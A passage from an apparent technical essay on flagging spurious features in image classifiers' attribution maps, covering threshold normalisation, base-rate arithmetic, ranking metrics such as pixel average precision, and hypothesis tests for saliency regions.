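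Localisation researchers deal with differences in scale by normalising each map. They either divide every score by the map's maximum or also shift the scores so that the minimum becomes zero:

$$\bar s_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\max s}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat s_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\min s}{\max s-\min s}$$

Normalisation removes the units, but it also removes information that a flagging rule needs. The highest score in every image becomes 1, so any tau below 1 flags something in every image, including those where the classifier relies only on the duck. Scores of 0.50 and 0.10 in one photograph become identical to scores of 0.05 and 0.01 in another. If a watermark scores ten times as high as the lake, the lake's normalised score is 0.1, however much the lake affects the output.

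The choice between the two formulas matters too. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1 under the first formula and 0, 0.5 and 1 under the second, so a tau of 0.6 keeps the middle feature only under the first. In Choe and colleagues' extended experiments, the method with the 0.15 threshold averaged 0.2 points above CAM under the first formula and 0.5 points below it under the second.

Someone who found a suitable tau would still have to set epsilon and delta, and the false alarms of the three conditions can add up. To guarantee that the rule wrongly flags at most 5% of core features, the three false alarm rates must total no more than 5%, or about 1.7% each if split equally. Thresholds that strict would miss more spurious features. Tuning three thresholds together is also hard, because ten candidate values for each make 1,000 combinations, and some of them will look good by luck on a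 small set of labelled images.

### How many of the flags would be wrong

Suppose the thresholds work fairly well. LIME divides a photograph into 50 superpixels. Three show a spurious feature that the classifier uses, 12 show core features that it uses, and 35 are irrelevant, meaning that they aren't part of the duck and don't affect the output. The rule flags these three kinds at rates of 80%, 60% and 5%. (All the numbers are invented.)

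| Kind of superpixel | Number | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Core | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
| Irrelevant | 35 | 5% | 1.75 |
| All | 50 | | 11.35 |

The rule flags about 11.35 superpixels, of which only 2.4 (21%) are spurious. It finds most of the spurious superpixels and rarely flags an irrelevant one, but it also flags many core ones, which score high for the same reason and are four times as common. If training then masks the flagged superpixels, it blacks out more than half of the duck's core features.

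Raising the threshold tau helps only a little. If a stricter setting flagged 60% of the spurious patches, 30% of the core ones and 1% of the irrelevant ones, about 31% of the flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct while the rule still flagged 80% of the spurious patches and 5% of the irrelevant ones, it could flag only about 5% of the core patches. To do that, it would have to tell core features from spurious ones when both score high.

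In the example, every photograph also contains the spurious feature. If only one in four does, and the spurious patches in the other three are replaced by irrelevant ones, the share of correct flags falls to about 6%. Spurious patches make up 20% of the patches that affect the output in the example, which isn't unrealistically low, since crowd workers judged 14% of the high-scoring features in Salient ImageNet to be spurious.

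Bilodeau and colleagues judge a flagging rule by its detection and false alarm rates. To work out from these rates how many flags are correct, an engineer also needs an estimate of how common spurious features are, which is usually unavailable for a new dataset.

### Labelling a few images

People can provide the estimate by checking a sample of the flags. If they judge 100 flags and find 21 spurious, the true share probably lies between 13% and 29%. At 11 flags per photograph, this takes about nine photographs. Flags from the same photograph tend to be alike, though, so a sample from more photographs would be safer. The same people could mark the core regions in some images and choose the thresholds that work best on those images.

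Labels make the choice of tau less arbitrary, but a good tau may not exist. In the example with the head, water and feet, even the tau that does best on labelled images makes at least one mistake. Values that suit ducks may not suit radiographs or even other birds, so a large dataset needs labels for many classes. Choe and colleagues used ten images with labelled object locations for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 10,000 in all.

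Those labels may also be more useful for training than for tuning. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network on the images with labelled object locations that the other methods had used for tuning. It averaged 75.7%, while CAM averaged 63.8% and a plain blob in the centre of each image averaged 52.3%. In the extended version, one labelled image per class was enough to beat CAM on two of the datasets, and three per class were enough on ImageNet. Their task was to find objects, not spurious features, but the same reasoning probably applies. Someone who has marked the lakes in a set of duck photographs can penalise the network's gradients there, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares, without setting tau.

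### Using rankings instead of cut-offs

A ranking avoids the choice of a single cut-off, and rescaling all the scores doesn't change it. For localisation, Choe and colleagues propose pixel average precision, which lowers tau step by step and combines the results. At each step, precision is the share of the selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the method has selected so far:

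$$\mathrm{PxAP}=\sum_l \mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\bigr]$$

If the duck's head, the water and the feet cover equal areas and rank in that order, recall rises by half at the head, where precision is 1, and by another half at the feet, where precision is two thirds. Average precision is then ½ + ⅓, or about 0.83, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking. The score is lower because the water ranks above the feet, and calculating it doesn't require setting tau. However, it pools pixels from many images, so it still depends on how each map was normalised.

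Choe and colleagues used this measure to test several attribution methods on photographs of 100 kinds of object, after blurring the maps. Averaged over three network designs, CAM scored 60.5%, Integrated Gradients 57.5% and the plain gradient 54.8%. A blob in the centre of every image scored 46.7%, so the gradient maps located the objects only moderately better than a guess that they were in the centre. A low score doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background. A network that recognised ducks by the bill alone would also score low, because its map would miss the rest of the bird.

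Rankings can help someone decide where to look first, but they don't identify which features are spurious. The lemma is about the order of the scores, so it applies to rankings as much as to cut-offs. Every photograph also has ten highest-ranking patches, whether or not the classifier has learned anything spurious.

### Testing whether a score is significant

Statistical tests can replace an arbitrary threshold with an error rate that the user chooses. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, replace a region of the image with plausible content from a generative model and ask whether the original output is unusually high compared with the outputs for the replacements. If $K$ replacements give outputs $\tilde t_1,\dots,\tilde t_K$ and the original gives $t$, the p-value for the region is

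$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: \tilde t_k\ge t\}}{K+1}$$

If none of 99 replacements reaches the original output, the p-value is 0.01. A standard correction for multiple tests then limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported regions that have no effect.

Thousands of replacements per region would take too long for a large network, so Burns and colleagues also propose a test that needs only one. Let $z_i$ be the fall in the output when region $i$ is replaced. If a region has no effect, $z_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance, and the test picks the smallest cut-off $z^*$ for which

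$$\frac{1+\#\{i:z_i\le -z^*\}}{\#\{i:z_i\ge z^*\}}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. If 20 regions lower the output by at least 0.05 and one raises it by at least 0.05, the ratio is 2/20, so a cut-off of 0.05 is acceptable for $\alpha=0.1$. Multiplying all the outputs by 100 multiplies the cut-off by 100 and selects the same regions, which solves the problem of units. The strict guarantee requires the $z_i$ to be independent, which patches of one photograph usually aren't, but the test also kept to its limit in some simulations without independence.

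In one photograph of two impalas, LIME selected the animal on the left and the test selected the one on the right. Replacing the right-hand impala greatly lowered the probability of "impala", while replacing the left-hand one hardly changed it. The test can therefore correct some errors in the attribution scores.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) also uses the count of large negative values to set its cut-off. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) controls the share of unimportant concepts in an explanation, because a large coefficient in a linear model may reflect noise or correlated inputs. *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (2018) tests large groups of features first and divides a group only if altering it has a significant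 effect. This could help with the lake, whose patches may each have little effect.

All of these methods test the hypothesis that a feature has no effect, or no importance for the prediction. They limit how often someone wrongly rejects that hypothesis, but not how often someone wrongly calls a feature spurious. The duck's head and the lake both affect the output, so a good test detects both.

### Testing the pixels instead of the classifier

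Other tests start with the highlighted region. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) takes the pixels whose CAM score is at least a threshold $\tau$ and compares their average brightness with that of the same pixels in a reference image. An ordinary test would give misleadingly small p-values because the region was selected using the same image, perhaps for the brightness being tested. Correcting for every region that could have been selected is impractical, since an image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions.

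Miwa and colleagues calculate the p-value only over images in which the network would have highlighted the same region. As a simplified example, suppose the difference in brightness has a standard normal distribution when nothing is wrong, and the network highlights the region only if the difference exceeds 2. For an observed difference of 2.2, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.014. But 61% of the differences above 2 are also above 2.2, so the corrected p-value is 0.61 and the difference is not statistically significant. The correction raised the p-value from 0.00 to 0.43 on a brain scan without a tumour and left it at 0.00 on a scan with one.

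The correction makes the p-value valid for a test of brightness, but that test doesn't show whether the region affects the classifier's output. A bright hospital tag that is missing from the reference image could easily be significant. The user must still supply tau to define the region. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) has the same limits when it compares highlighted pixels with the rest of the image. *si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) provides software that compares the region with the background, its surroundings or a reference image, and all three comparisons use pixel values.

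The choice of reference can bring in some knowledge of what is relevant. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) study networks that detect cancer in microscope slides and give each patch of tissue an attention score. They warn that staining artefacts may cause high attention, and regard the scores as a useful ranking of candidates that needs further evidence. Their test compares each high-attention patch with a similar patch of normal tissue. If some of the normal patches have the same staining artefact, the comparison may show that the artefact is not unusual. If none do, the artefact itself can make the difference significant. The choice of normal tissue therefore determines much of what the test can detect. Hashimoto and colleagues fix tau in advance or estimate it from separate data.

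Even a perfect test for effects would leave most of the base-rate problem in place. In the photograph with 50 superpixels, it would report the 3 spurious patches and the 12 core ones, but none of the 35 irrelevant ones. Only 20% of the reported patches would be spurious, about the same share as with the three rough thresholds.
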